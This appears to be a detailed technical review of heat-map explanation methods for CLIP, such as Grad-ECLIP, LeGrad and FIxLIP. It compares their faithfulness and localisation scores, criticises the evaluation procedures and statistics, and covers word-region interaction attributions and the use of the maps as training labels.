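Bousselham and colleagues use positive and negative perturbation instead. Positive perturbation removes the highest-ranked regions first, like deletion, so low accuracy indicates a good map. Negative perturbation removes the lowest-ranked regions first, so high accuracy does. This second test is insertion run backwards, because removing the lowest-ranked 70% of a photo leaves the same picture as inserting the highest-ranked 30%, if the missing regions are filled the same way.

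The two groups look at different parts of the curve, though. Zhao and colleagues' insertion test shows CLIP between 0 and 50% of the photo, so it depends heavily on the map's few brightest patches. Negative perturbation starts with the whole photo and stops when 10% is left, so it depends more on whether the map ranks useless areas lowest.

### Rivals that do not use the gradient

Both groups also tested methods that don't build their maps from a gradient of the score:

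- MaskCLIP takes the value vectors from the last attention step, passes them through the remaining linear layers and compares each result with the text vector.
- CLIP Surgery makes a similar comparison after changing the encoder's attention steps and removing redundant features, which is meant to suppress noise in the background.
- M2IB searches, for each image and caption, for a compressed representation that keeps only what the two have in common.
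- RISE scores many randomly masked copies of the photo and brightens the pixels that were visible in the high-scoring copies.
- TextSpan is Bousselham and colleagues' name for a map based on Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt's decomposition, which colours each patch by how far its direct contribution to the image vector points towards the text.

### Grad-ECLIP's scores

Zhao and colleagues ran the deletion and insertion tests on the 50,000 ImageNet validation photos, with the true class as the caption, and on MS COCO, where CLIP had to find the right photo for a caption or the right caption for a photo. All scores count only CLIP's first choice:

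| Method | ImageNet deletion | ImageNet insertion | ImageNet IMD | COCO IMD, finding the photo | COCO IMD, finding the caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.246 | 0.384 | 0.137 | 0.033 | 0.051 |
| CLIP Surgery | 0.312 | 0.383 | 0.070 | −0.037 | −0.061 |
| MaskCLIP | 0.285 | 0.334 | 0.049 | 0.010 | 0.038 |
| GAE | 0.336 | 0.361 | 0.025 | −0.017 | 0.012 |
| M2IB | 0.363 | 0.335 | −0.028 | −0.033 | 0.000 |
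| Grad-CAM | 0.342 | 0.268 | −0.074 | −0.069 | −0.101 |
| Rollout | 0.408 | 0.280 | −0.128 | −0.065 | −0.052 |
| Raw attention | 0.383 | 0.249 | −0.134 | −0.046 | −0.038 |

The last column differs from the published one because two of the paper's COCO columns for IMD appear to be swapped. The values here are therefore calculated as insertion minus deletion.

Most of Grad-ECLIP's lead comes from the deletion test. On ImageNet insertion, it only ties with CLIP Surgery. When CLIP had to find the caption, GAE did slightly better than Grad-ECLIP on insertion (0.210 against 0.206) and MaskCLIP did slightly better on deletion (0.152 against 0.155), but no other method did well on both.

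To test the word maps, Zhao and colleagues deleted or inserted one word at a time for five steps. Grad-ECLIP's two IMD values, printed as 0.076 for finding the photo and 0.030 for finding the caption, are swapped. Subtraction gives 0.029 for the photo and 0.077 for the caption, which matches the eight-layer result in their layer experiment. GAE is second, with about 0.007 and 0.022. Raw attention and M2IB did very badly. As their top-ranked words were inserted, CLIP found the right photo less than 1% of the time on average.

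The significance tests behind these results are weaker than they look. Zhao and colleagues compare the best two methods by pairing their curves step by step, so 100 steps count as 100 observations. But CLIP receives almost the same pictures at neighbouring steps, so the observations aren't independent, and the p-values don't measure how much the lead would vary with other photos. With 50,000 photos, an IMD gap of 0.067 is still unlikely to be luck. The text curves have only five steps, so their reported p = 0.019 provides little evidence.

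Repeating the ImageNet test with CLIP's predicted class as the caption lowered Grad-ECLIP's IMD to 0.113 and GAE's to −0.007. A drop is expected because the test counts how often CLIP picks the true class, and a map for a wrong prediction explains a different class. M2IB's score barely changed, which suggests that its maps don't respond much to the caption.

### LeGrad's scores

Bousselham and colleagues also used the 50,000 ImageNet validation photos, but with OpenCLIP models. Their localisation score on OpenImagesV7, p-mIoU, measures overlap at the points that annotators had marked. These are the results for the true class, in percent:

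| Model | Method | Lowest-ranked removed first (higher is better) | Highest-ranked removed first (lower is better) | p-mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | LeGrad | 52.3 | 14.0 | 48.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | TextSpan | 52.8 | 14.3 | 9.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | GAE | 49.3 | 17.7 | 5.9 |
| ViT-L/14 | LeGrad | 54.5 | 15.2 | 47.7 |
| ViT-L/14 | TextSpan | 54.4 | 16.1 | 21.7 |
| ViT-L/14 | GAE | 50.4 | 20.1 | 2.5 |
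| ViT-H/14 | LeGrad | 61.7 | 18.3 | 46.5 |
| ViT-H/14 | TextSpan | 61.9 | 19.1 | 23.7 |
| ViT-H/14 | GAE | 56.6 | 26.2 | 9.5 |

LeGrad and TextSpan are practically tied on faithfulness. Bousselham and colleagues write that LeGrad is slightly better when the lowest-ranked regions are removed first, but their scores show its small advantage when the highest-ranked regions are removed first.

The localisation gap is very large, but part of it may come from the test's cut-off at 0.5, which lowers the scores of maps with a few very bright patches.

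Another of their experiments supports this reading. On ImageNet photos with outlined objects, LeGrad's overlap at the 0.5 threshold was 58.7%, against 40.3% for TextSpan. The two methods were much closer on average precision, at 82.5% and 81.4%. That measure needs no threshold because it depends only on how the map ranks the pixels. LeGrad's fivefold lead on OpenImages with ViT-B/16 may therefore also largely reflect the threshold, but Bousselham and colleagues report no threshold-free score that would test this.

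When the lowest-ranked regions were removed first, LeGrad led GAE by only 0.7 points on an ordinary Vision Transformer classifier, compared with 3.0 points on CLIP's ViT-B/16. The smaller lead fits the earlier evidence that GAE works particularly poorly on CLIP.

Neither group tested the other's method, and no direct comparison of Grad-ECLIP and LeGrad seems to have been published. Under deletion, average accuracy is 27% lower with Grad-ECLIP than with GAE, and 21% lower with LeGrad than with GAE, but these figures can't be used to rank the two methods because the tests remove different shares of the photo and use models with different weights. The overlap scores for GAE differ even more. On photos from the same segmentation collection, Zhao and colleagues report 0.089 and Bousselham and colleagues report 47.5%. The second group probably also counts how well the map leaves out the background.

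### Finding the object without finding the evidence

CLIP Surgery shows how localisation and faithfulness can come apart. On 12,419 outlined ImageNet photos, Zhao and colleagues got these results:

| Method | Peak inside the object | Share of map value inside the object | Average precision | Overlap with the outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.890 | 0.600 | 0.566 | 0.287 |
| CLIP Surgery | 0.576 | 0.398 | 0.461 | 0.347 |
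| MaskCLIP | 0.404 | 0.141 | 0.456 | 0.248 |
| GAE | 0.471 | 0.444 | 0.407 | 0.089 |

CLIP Surgery covers the object best but trails both Grad-ECLIP and MaskCLIP on deletion. Zhao and colleagues explain that CLIP Surgery gives nearly the same high value to the whole object, so deletion doesn't start with the pixels that matter most. These uniform values matter less for insertion, since adding any part of the object helps.

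*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) reports that dense maps of language models do worse in deletion and insertion tests because a little noise can change how the words are ranked. The same could happen to patches with almost equal values in an even map, so some of CLIP Surgery's poor deletion score may come from the test's reliance on strict order.

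However, a correct heat map can localise poorly. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) compared explanations of 11 image classifiers with regions that annotators had marked. Some models classified well even though their explanations had localisation precision close to zero, perhaps because the models relied on something outside the marked regions. The size of the marked region also affects localisation scores, and in this study it averaged 29.7% of the image for pet photos but 1.4% for X-rays of collapsed lungs.

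### Running times

Zhao and colleagues found that one map takes 0.012 seconds with MaskCLIP, 0.017 with Grad-ECLIP, 0.58 with M2IB, 2.9 with CLIP Surgery and 6.2 with RISE. Mapping the 50,000 ImageNet photos would therefore take 14 minutes with Grad-ECLIP and more than three and a half days with RISE. RISE's slowness is one reason Zhao and colleagues compared it only visually.

Bousselham and colleagues report that LeGrad produces 96 maps per second, Grad-CAM 108, GAE 21 and TextSpan 3.8. They attribute GAE's slowness to its matrix multiplications, which is hard to believe because twelve products of 197 × 197 matrices need about 0.09 billion multiplications, while one pass of a photo through ViT-B/16 needs about 17 billion. Differences in the code are a more likely cause.

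### What happens when pixels disappear

When a test replaces a third of a photo with noise, accuracy may fall because information is gone or because the photo no longer resembles the ordinary pictures CLIP was trained on. Cedro and Chlebus give this as a reason why removal tests are hard to interpret. In principle the damage is the same for every method, but the pattern of removed pixels differs from map to map. One compact hole and a hundred scattered ones could disturb the encoder differently, even if they remove equally useful information.

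Test results also depend on what fills the masked areas. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) criticises explanation methods that mask the photo because their maps change with the filling, such as black patches, noise or blur. Deletion tests mask the photo too, so they have the same weakness. In the paper's own tests, which follow Zhao and colleagues' procedure, deletion fills the holes with noise while insertion starts from a blank canvas, so IMD subtracts accuracies measured with two different fillings. Grad-ECLIP's loosened attention weight helped in Zhao and colleagues' image tests but hurt in Cui and Fan's, which shows that details of the procedure can reverse a ranking.

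Another problem is that a heat map explains the matching score for one caption, while the ImageNet tests record whether that caption still scores higher than 999 others. Suppose the snout in a photo of a husky raises the scores for "husky" and "malamute" by 0.05 each. A correct map for "husky" highlights the snout, but removing it doesn't change which of the two captions scores higher. Measuring the drop in the caption's score would better match what the map explains. Zhao and colleagues do this for the example in their opening figure, and Cui and Fan do it for captions, but the large image tests use accuracy.

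A high insertion score can come from a map that describes the wrong computation. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) tested maps optimised directly for insertion on two convolutional classifiers. These maps scored very well but depended less on the internal pathways that the network used for the intact photo. Restricting the optimisation to those pathways fixed this but lowered the insertion score somewhat. The finding is a reason not to choose a method by its insertion score alone, though it isn't direct evidence against the maps from Grad-ECLIP and LeGrad, which don't optimise for insertion.

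### Who sets up the competition

Researchers who propose a new method also choose how to run the methods they compare it with. Bousselham and colleagues searched for Grad-CAM's best layer, but their results show how much such choices matter. Leaving the class token out of Grad-CAM's average lowered its score on ViT-B/16 from 45.3 to 41.3 when the lowest-ranked regions were removed first. That change is larger than LeGrad's three-point lead over GAE. Grad-CAM's score on the same model also drops from 45.3 to 32.0 when the map is for the predicted class, and no other method shows a gap close to that size. Perhaps the two Grad-CAM runs used different settings.

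Zhao and colleagues chose the number of layers for Grad-ECLIP on the same part of COCO that they used to compare it with other methods. This gives Grad-ECLIP an advantage, though apparently not a decisive one. For text, it does worse than GAE when it uses one layer but better with every other number of layers they tried.

Agarwal and colleagues later used the same tests to compare their method, CCI, with older ones. CCI groups patches with similar vectors into clusters, then blocks attention to one cluster at a time in every layer and colours the cluster by how far the matching score falls. It clearly beat Grad-ECLIP on ImageNet, scoring 0.181 against 0.246 on deletion and 0.418 against 0.384 on insertion. On COCO it almost halved the deletion score for finding the photo, from 0.125 to 0.065. Their scores for the older methods match Zhao and colleagues' to the last printed digit, so Agarwal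 and colleagues probably copied them. If so, the comparison is not an independent check of Grad-ECLIP's results. It also doesn't include LeGrad.

CCI has an advantage in a removal test because it makes its map by removing patches. More surprisingly, it does better than Grad-ECLIP with a much coarser map. All patches in a cluster get the same value, so the example pictures, which use seven clusters, have at most seven different values, compared with Grad-ECLIP's 196. Redundancy may be the reason. If either of two patches is enough to recognise a dog, a small change to one hardly affects the score, so both get a small gradient even though removing both would lower the score.

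### The user study

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the maps help people predict what CLIP will do. They showed 34 participants photos with two captions each and asked which caption CLIP would score higher. Each participant judged five photos without heat maps and then five with Grad-ECLIP's maps. Before each set, participants saw a few examples with CLIP's actual scores. Accuracy rose from 67.6% to 80.0%, or 21 more correct answers out of 170.

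The set with heat maps always came second. Zhao and colleagues chose this order so that the maps wouldn't influence people's first impression of CLIP. They also varied which photos appeared in which set, so easier photos can't explain the improvement. But people may have improved through practice, since by the second set everyone had answered five questions and seen a second batch of examples with scores. A control group that did both sets without maps would have shown how much people improve anyway.

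The statistics are borderline too. The reported result, t(33) = 1.904 with p = 0.032, comes from a one-sided test, which counts only an improvement as evidence. A two-sided test gives p of about 0.065, above the usual 0.05 threshold. The participants also saw no maps from another method, so the study can't show that Grad-ECLIP's maps are more helpful than GAE's or than a plain outline of the object.

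### Small changes to the photo

If two photos look the same to a person and get nearly the same score from CLIP, a reader would expect their maps to be similar. In a bachelor's thesis, *Quantifying Explanation Sensitivity in CLIP*, Calixto (2025) tested this for nine methods on ViT-B/16, again without LeGrad. Calixto altered the pixels of 5,285 photos by up to 4, 8, 16 or 32 brightness levels out of 255, in the direction that raises the matching score.

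Grad-ECLIP's ranking of pixels changed least. The rank correlation between its maps before and after was 0.655 for the smallest change and 0.615 for the largest. CLIP Surgery followed with 0.636 and 0.588, and RISE scored below 0.01. SSIM, which measures how similar two images are in local structure, gave a different order. Raw attention came first with 0.877 and 0.868, while Grad-ECLIP scored 0.56 and 0.52. Calixto points out that a map can be stable because it doesn't respond to the photo.

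A third measure compared the 100 brightest pixels. One patch has 256 pixels, so this mostly shows whether the same patch stayed brightest. Grad-ECLIP's overlap was 0.185 at best. RISE's was 0.002, which is what two random sets of 100 pixels would give.

An unchanged photo should give a correlation of 1, yet Grad-ECLIP's correlation is already down to 0.655 after the smallest change and falls only another 0.04 when the change is eight times as large. Something besides the size of the change may be lowering the correlation. For RISE, the random masks are a likely cause, since they can differ between two runs on the same photo. Running every method twice on unaltered photos would show whether the correlation falls even when the photo stays the same.

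A map can also change without being wrong. Calixto altered the photos specifically to raise the score, so CLIP's computation changed too, and a faithful map should reflect that. The study is better evidence about how far to trust a map's fine details. If a barely visible change to a photo can move the brightest patch, that patch's exact position deserves little weight.

### Random weights

Another check replaces a model's trained weights with random ones. If the map hardly changes, it can't be showing what the model learned and may just trace edges or other features of the photo. Cedro and Chlebus found that pretraining made explanations of image classifiers depend more on the learned weights. No one seems to have published this check for gradient-based maps of CLIP. It matters most for Grad-ECLIP, because its image maps come from an encoder that has a merged attention head and classifies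 very poorly.

The "sanity check" that Bousselham and colleagues ran on LeGrad is a different kind of test. It used a Vision Transformer classifier and FunnyBirds, a set of artificial bird images designed for testing explanations part by part. LeGrad beat an older method based on relevance propagation on four of six measures and lost on two. Rollout ignores the class, so it scored zero, as expected, on target sensitivity, which tests whether the map changes with the class. Artificial birds avoid some of the problems caused by cutting holes in photos, because a program can draw the same bird without its beak. Nobody seems to have built a comparable test for CLIP, with captions in place of classes.

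## What the maps show about phrases, and what one map cannot show

Zhao and colleagues also used Grad-ECLIP to study how CLIP handles phrases such as "young horse". For each of 60 MS COCO photos, they chose a base word that fits ("horse"), a second word that also fits ("young") and one that doesn't ("white"). Half of the photos tested adjectives and half tested verbs. They combined the maps for the separate words in three ways and measured the cosine similarity between each result and the map for the whole phrase:

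| Combination of the word maps | Adjective and noun, fits | Adjective and noun, doesn't fit | Verb and noun, fits | Verb and noun, doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.975 | 0.948 | 0.981 | 0.976 |
| Maximum at each position | 0.962 | 0.932 | 0.974 | 0.971 |
| Product | 0.787 | 0.581 | 0.723 | 0.540 |

Zhao and colleagues infer that CLIP splits a phrase into words, attends to each one and adds the results. They suggest this could help CLIP handle categories it wasn't trained on. When the word added to the noun didn't fit the image, as with "white" in "white horse", the phrase's map was almost the same as the noun's.

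Adding two word maps does only slightly better than taking their maximum, as you would expect when the maps overlap. For example, the maps (4, 1, 0) and (1, 2, 0) have a sum of (5, 3, 0) and a maximum of (4, 2, 0). The cosine similarity between the sum and the maximum is 0.997.

### Why the maps add up

In Grad-ECLIP's formula, only the gradient depends on the caption. With $t$ and $f$ again for the text and image vectors scaled to length 1, the map before clipping is

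$$H(t) = L\big(t - (t \cdot f)\, f\big)$$

where $L$ is a linear function that stays the same for every caption of that photo. If the text vector for "young horse" is a weighted sum of the vectors for "young" and "horse", its map must be the same weighted sum of their maps. The additivity can therefore come entirely from the text encoder. It doesn't show that CLIP looks for "young" and "horse" separately in the photo, since the image encoder never receives either word.

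A method without gradients would give the same result. If blanking out a patch changes the image vector from $f$ to $f'$, the score falls by $t \cdot (f - f')$, which is also linear in $t$. Apart from clipping, any maps built from changes in the matching score will add up whenever the text vectors do. Additivity is thus a fact about CLIP's text vectors and its use of a cosine.

The most direct control would fit each phrase's text vector as a weighted sum of its words' vectors and measure what is left over, without using heat maps. *ABE-CLIP* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that found such sums approximate the vectors of compound concepts. Another control would replace one of the words. If the combined maps for "metal" and "horse" are almost as close to the map for "young horse" as the combined maps for "young" and "horse" are, a similarity of 0.975 means little. Zhao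 and colleagues compared ways of combining the right words but didn't report a comparison with wrong ones.

Their matching scores fit simple addition less well. They divided each score by the base word's score and tested how well the second word's score predicted the phrase's. The second word's score explained 61% of the variation for words that fitted and only 11% for words that didn't. Either the weights in the sum vary a lot between phrases, or the text vectors don't simply add.

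### Colours, positions and abstract words

Zhao and colleagues then tested attributes on 50 images from CLEVR, a dataset of computer-generated scenes with simple solid objects. They compared the map for a text such as "red object" with the outlines of the objects the text describes. The average cosine similarity was 0.67 for colour, 0.60 for shape, 0.58 for material, 0.46 for size and 0.28 for location. They conclude that CLIP distinguishes colours well, has limited knowledge of shape and material, and is weak at size and position.

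These similarities also depend on how much of the image the outlines cover. A uniform map would score 0.5 if the outlined objects filled a quarter of the image, but only 0.2 if they filled 4% of it. Low coverage may have reduced the scores for "small" and "left". Coverage probably doesn't explain why colour came first, because CLEVR has eight colours and only two materials, so objects of one colour usually cover less of the image than objects of one material. There is also separate evidence for the weakness on location, since adding "left" to "sphere" did not change how closely the map matched the left-hand object.

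Zhao and colleagues took the 1,000 most frequent words in a set of MS COCO captions and averaged each word's importance in Grad-ECLIP's word maps. They compared these averages with people's ratings of how concrete each word is. More concrete words tended to be more important, and concreteness explained 32% of the variation in importance ($r^2 = 0.32$).

They saw no obvious relationship with word frequency and concluded that frequency doesn't explain the effect. However, CLIP's training captions aren't public, so they counted words in OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, where word frequencies can differ from those in captions. Part of speech could also matter. Abstract words in captions include many like "of" and "with", which suit almost any photo and so do little to distinguish between photos. A regression that included part of speech would show whether concreteness matters among nouns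 alone.

### Which word matched which region

Suppose an image shows a red cube and a yellow cylinder, with the caption "a red cube and a yellow cylinder". Swapping the colours in the caption gives "a yellow cube and a red cylinder", which is false but contains the same words. If the text vector is close to a sum of word vectors, the swap hardly changes it. The matching score and both maps then stay nearly the same, with both objects bright in the image and both colours shaded in the caption.

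Even if CLIP assigned the colours correctly, the two maps could not show it. In this invented example, each number is the strength of the match between a word and an object:

| Pair | Correct matches | Crossed matches |
|---|---|---|
| "red" and the cube | 0.10 | 0 |
| "red" and the cylinder | 0 | 0.10 |
| "yellow" and the cube | 0 | 0.10 |
| "yellow" and the cylinder | 0.10 | 0 |
| Total for each object | 0.10 | 0.10 |
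| Total for each word | 0.10 | 0.10 |

An image map is like a list of totals for the objects, and a word map is like a list of totals for the words, but neither shows which words go with which objects. Zhao and colleagues leave linking words to image regions for future work.

CLIP can match a color to the wrong object. For a photo of a blue scooter in front of a green vintage car, Zhang and colleagues found that "blue vintage car" scored higher than "green vintage car". When they compared each token of "a yellow cylinder and a red cube" with the image patches, "red" matched the cylinder. Their remedy, ABE-CLIP, adjusts the word vectors to strengthen the right pairings, averages each word's similarity to its best-matching patches, and mixes the result with the original score. This improves matching without further training, but it creates a new score, so it can't explain the original one.

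### Second-order attribution

In *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions* (2024), Moeller, Tilli and colleagues calculate one number for every pair of a text token and an image patch. Their method extends *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders* (2023), which did the same for pairs of text tokens in models that compare two texts using the same encoder.

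Let $g(a)$ be the image vector for photo $a$ and $h(b)$ the text vector for caption $b$, so that the score is $g(a) \cdot h(b)$. The method needs two uninformative baselines, a black image $r_a$ and a row of padding tokens $r_b$. It splits up the quantity

$$g(a)\cdot h(b) - g(r_a)\cdot h(b) - g(a)\cdot h(r_b) + g(r_a)\cdot h(r_b)$$

which equals $\big(g(a) - g(r_a)\big) \cdot \big(h(b) - h(r_b)\big)$. The photo and the caption now appear in separate factors, so the method can divide the first among the patches and the second among the words.

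Like integrated gradients, it moves from the baseline to the real input in $N$ equal steps and averages derivatives along the way. Here the derivatives form a Jacobian, the table of how every entry of the output vector responds to every input number. For the image encoder, the average is

$$J^a_{ki} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{\partial g_k}{\partial x_i}\Big(r_a + \tfrac{n}{N}(a - r_a)\Big)$$

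where $k$ numbers the entries of the image vector and $i$ the entries of the input. With the corresponding average $J^b$ for the text encoder, the score for a pair of input entries is

$$A_{ij} = \sum_k (a - r_a)_i\, J^a_{ki}\, J^b_{kj}\, (b - r_b)_j$$

The score for a patch and a text token is the sum of all the entries that belong to that pair. In effect, each patch gets a vector for its contribution to the image vector, each token gets one for its contribution to the text vector, and the pair's score is the dot product of these two vectors.

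The pair scores add up to the four-term quantity, apart from the error of using a finite number of steps. Moeller and colleagues treat them as parts of the matching score by assuming that the three terms with a baseline are close to zero. This assumption is doubtful for CLIP, because even mismatched images and texts had cosines of about 0.15 in Cui and Fan's examples. If a matching image and text score 0.29 and each baseline term is 0.15, the pair scores add up to only 0.14. They can still be used to rank the pairs, but they aren't shares of the full score.

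The calculation also takes a lot of computing. With an image vector of 512 entries and the 50 steps that Moeller and colleagues use, it requires 25,600 derivative vectors for the image encoder alone, while a Grad-ECLIP image map requires one. To keep the computation manageable, they start from the second-last hidden layer of each encoder instead of the pixels and words. At that layer, the token for "cube" may already contain information about "red", so a strong score between "cube" and a patch could partly come from the colour.

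### What the pair scores found

Moeller and colleagues tested the method on about 3,500 MS COCO pairs in which the caption names an object that appears once in the photo. With OpenAI's ViT-B/16, the patch with the highest score for the object's name fell inside the object's bounding box 79.0% of the time. The figure was 54.6% for Interaction-CAM, which amounts to the same formula with one step and baselines of zero. Averaging along the path and using real baselines together therefore raised accuracy by 24.4 percentage points.

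The ranking also did well when they removed patches. The area under the curve of the matching score was 16.3, compared with 20.5 for a random order (lower is better). When they removed words, the method and InteractionLIME, which fits a simpler model to CLIP's scores, were practically tied at 1.06 and 1.07. They didn't include Grad-ECLIP in these tests.

The closest test of the cube-and-cylinder problem used photos with two different named objects. The score between a name and its own object was positive in 97.1% of cases. The score between a name and the other object was negative in 65.6%, so in about a third of cases it did not count against the match. Many of these failures came from scenes whose objects usually appear together, such as bathrooms and baseball fields. The test covered objects, not attributes, so it doesn't show how often CLIP attaches a colour to the wrong object. A pair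 map could still reveal such an error. For the swapped caption, it might show "red" linked to the cube even though the caption assigns it to the cylinder.

### Measuring interactions by masking

Researchers can also measure interactions without derivatives, by hiding parts of the photo and caption. In the earlier example, blanking out the dog lowered the score by 0.08 and deleting the word "dog" lowered it by 0.07. If doing both lowers it by only 0.11, the interaction is 0.08 + 0.07 − 0.11 = 0.04. This is Moeller and colleagues' four-term quantity, applied to one region and one word.

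The result depends on what else is visible. Baniecki and colleagues therefore hide many random combinations of patches and words, and fit the scores with

$$\nu(M) \approx e_0 + \sum_{i \in M} e_i + \sum_{\{i,j\} \subseteq M} e_{ij}$$

where $M$ is the set of visible patches and words, $\nu(M)$ is CLIP's score for it, and $e_{ij}$ is the interaction of a pair. Their method, FIxLIP, is based on the Banzhaf index from game theory, which averages a player's effect over possible coalitions. A setting $p$ gives the probability that each patch or word stays visible. Raising it to 0.7 keeps the inputs closer to ordinary photos and captions.

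Scoring many masked photo-caption pairs takes less computation with CLIP because it encodes images and text separately. Encoding 1,448 masked photos and 1,448 masked captions takes 2,896 encoder runs, and pairing every photo with every caption then gives about 2.1 million scores, roughly the number Baniecki and colleagues use. Even so, 196 patches and 30 text tokens form 25,425 pairs, so for larger models Baniecki and colleagues usually keep only the 72 most important tokens.

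They compared methods on images made by joining four photos, with captions that named one to four of the objects. The score is the proportion of interaction strength with the right sign, positive for a word and its own object and negative for a word and the others:

| Method | 1 object | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAE | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
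| Moeller and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| FIxLIP, $p = 0.7$ | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

If every word has to share one positive map, even a perfect map of four objects puts only a quarter of its brightness on each word's own object, so Grad-ECLIP's decline doesn't mean that its maps get worse. The column for one object is a fairer comparison, and the gap there is much smaller.

Moeller and colleagues' method is best at linking several words to their objects. But Baniecki and colleagues found that it ranked patches and words poorly in deletion and insertion tests. They think this is because it leaves out the effects of single tokens and the interactions within the photo or within the caption. FIxLIP includes both. In one of their examples, the strongest interaction linked the word "doll" to a photo patch containing the printed word "dollar". An ordinary heat map could highlight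 the same patch without showing which word the patch had matched.

In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) fit decision trees to the masked scores and calculate the interactions from the trees. Their example for SigLIP 2 took only 2,048 model calls. They recommend correcting for the trees' errors mainly when there are fewer than 30 inputs, so with hundreds of patches the explanation depends on how closely the trees approximate the model.

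### Predicting where people look

In a 1999 experiment, Altmann and Kamide showed people a scene while they listened to a sentence. People who heard "the boy will eat" looked at the cake before the sentence mentioned it. Those who heard "the boy will move" showed no preference for the cake, because the boy could move several of the objects.

In *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments*, Shankar, von der Malsburg and Padó (2026) used Moeller and colleagues' pair scores to look for the same pattern in four CLIP models. For each of the 18 original scenes, they added up each object's scores for the words so far, set negative totals to zero and rescaled the rest to sum to 1. They then measured how far the target object's share exceeded the average share of the other objects.

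At the verb and the following "the", this preference was 0.267 higher for verbs like "eat" than for verbs like "move" ($p < 0.001$). Once the sentence named the object, the difference fell to 0.033 and was no longer significant. This matches the human pattern, though Shankar and colleagues did not compare the models with individual eye movements. They tried several ways of normalising the scores and reported the one that worked best. They excluded a fifth model because its scores for the target were already negative at the verb.

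"Eat" may point to the cake only because the two words appear together in training captions. Shankar and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the human experiment has the same ambiguity. They encoded each complete sentence once, relying on the text encoder's mask to stop "eat" from drawing on "cake". The mask keeps "cake" out of the token for "eat", but the end-of-text token draws on both words, so "cake" can still affect how much credit "eat" receives. Since "cake" follows both verbs, this may not explain the difference between them. Encoding each partial sentence as a separate caption would show whether it does.

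### Using the maps as training labels

In July 2026, Zhao and colleagues used Grad-ECLIP maps to improve CLIP's patch features. Their method, SFF-CLIP, extracts phrases such as "black car" from a caption and makes a map for each one, so nobody has to draw boxes or label regions. It uses each map as weights to average the patch features into one region vector. Training then moves this vector closer to the phrase's text vector and away from those of other phrases.

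The gains are large. The table compares the original ViT-B/16 with the same model after fine-tuning on captions alone and after SFF-CLIP:

| Test | Original | Captions alone | SFF-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the object in a given box, COCO | 41.4% | 44.7% | 62.2% |
| Naming the object in a given box, ADE20K | 18.6% | 20.1% | 29.4% |
| Detecting new categories, average precision | 19.4 | 20.1 | 28.8 |
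| Finding the photo for a caption, Flickr30k | 73.6% | 76.9% | 77.4% |

These results show that the maps locate objects well enough to serve as training labels. They are much weaker evidence that the maps are faithful, because a faithful map could highlight the lawn in a frisbee photo, which would make it a poor label.

A comparison of different maps supports this. In a separate run on COCO boxes, accuracy was 42.9% with captions alone, 54.2% with Grad-CAM maps, 54.3% with MaskCLIP maps and 57.8% with Grad-ECLIP maps. The two older methods each give about three quarters of Grad-ECLIP's gain over captions alone. Their accuracy is nearly identical, although MaskCLIP did far better than Grad-CAM in the ImageNet deletion and insertion tests.

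SFF-CLIP also weights each phrase by the highest value in its map, which is meant to exclude phrases that don't match the photo. In one example, "bananas" gets a weight of 0.21 and "Tuesday" gets 0.02. Without these weights, accuracy fell to 39.5%, below that of the original model. Zhao and colleagues conclude that mismatched phrases disrupt training. But removing the weights sets them all to 1, so the phrases in this example count 5 to 60 times as much relative to the ordinary caption training. Giving every phrase the same small weight would show how much of the benefit comes from excluding mismatched phrases.
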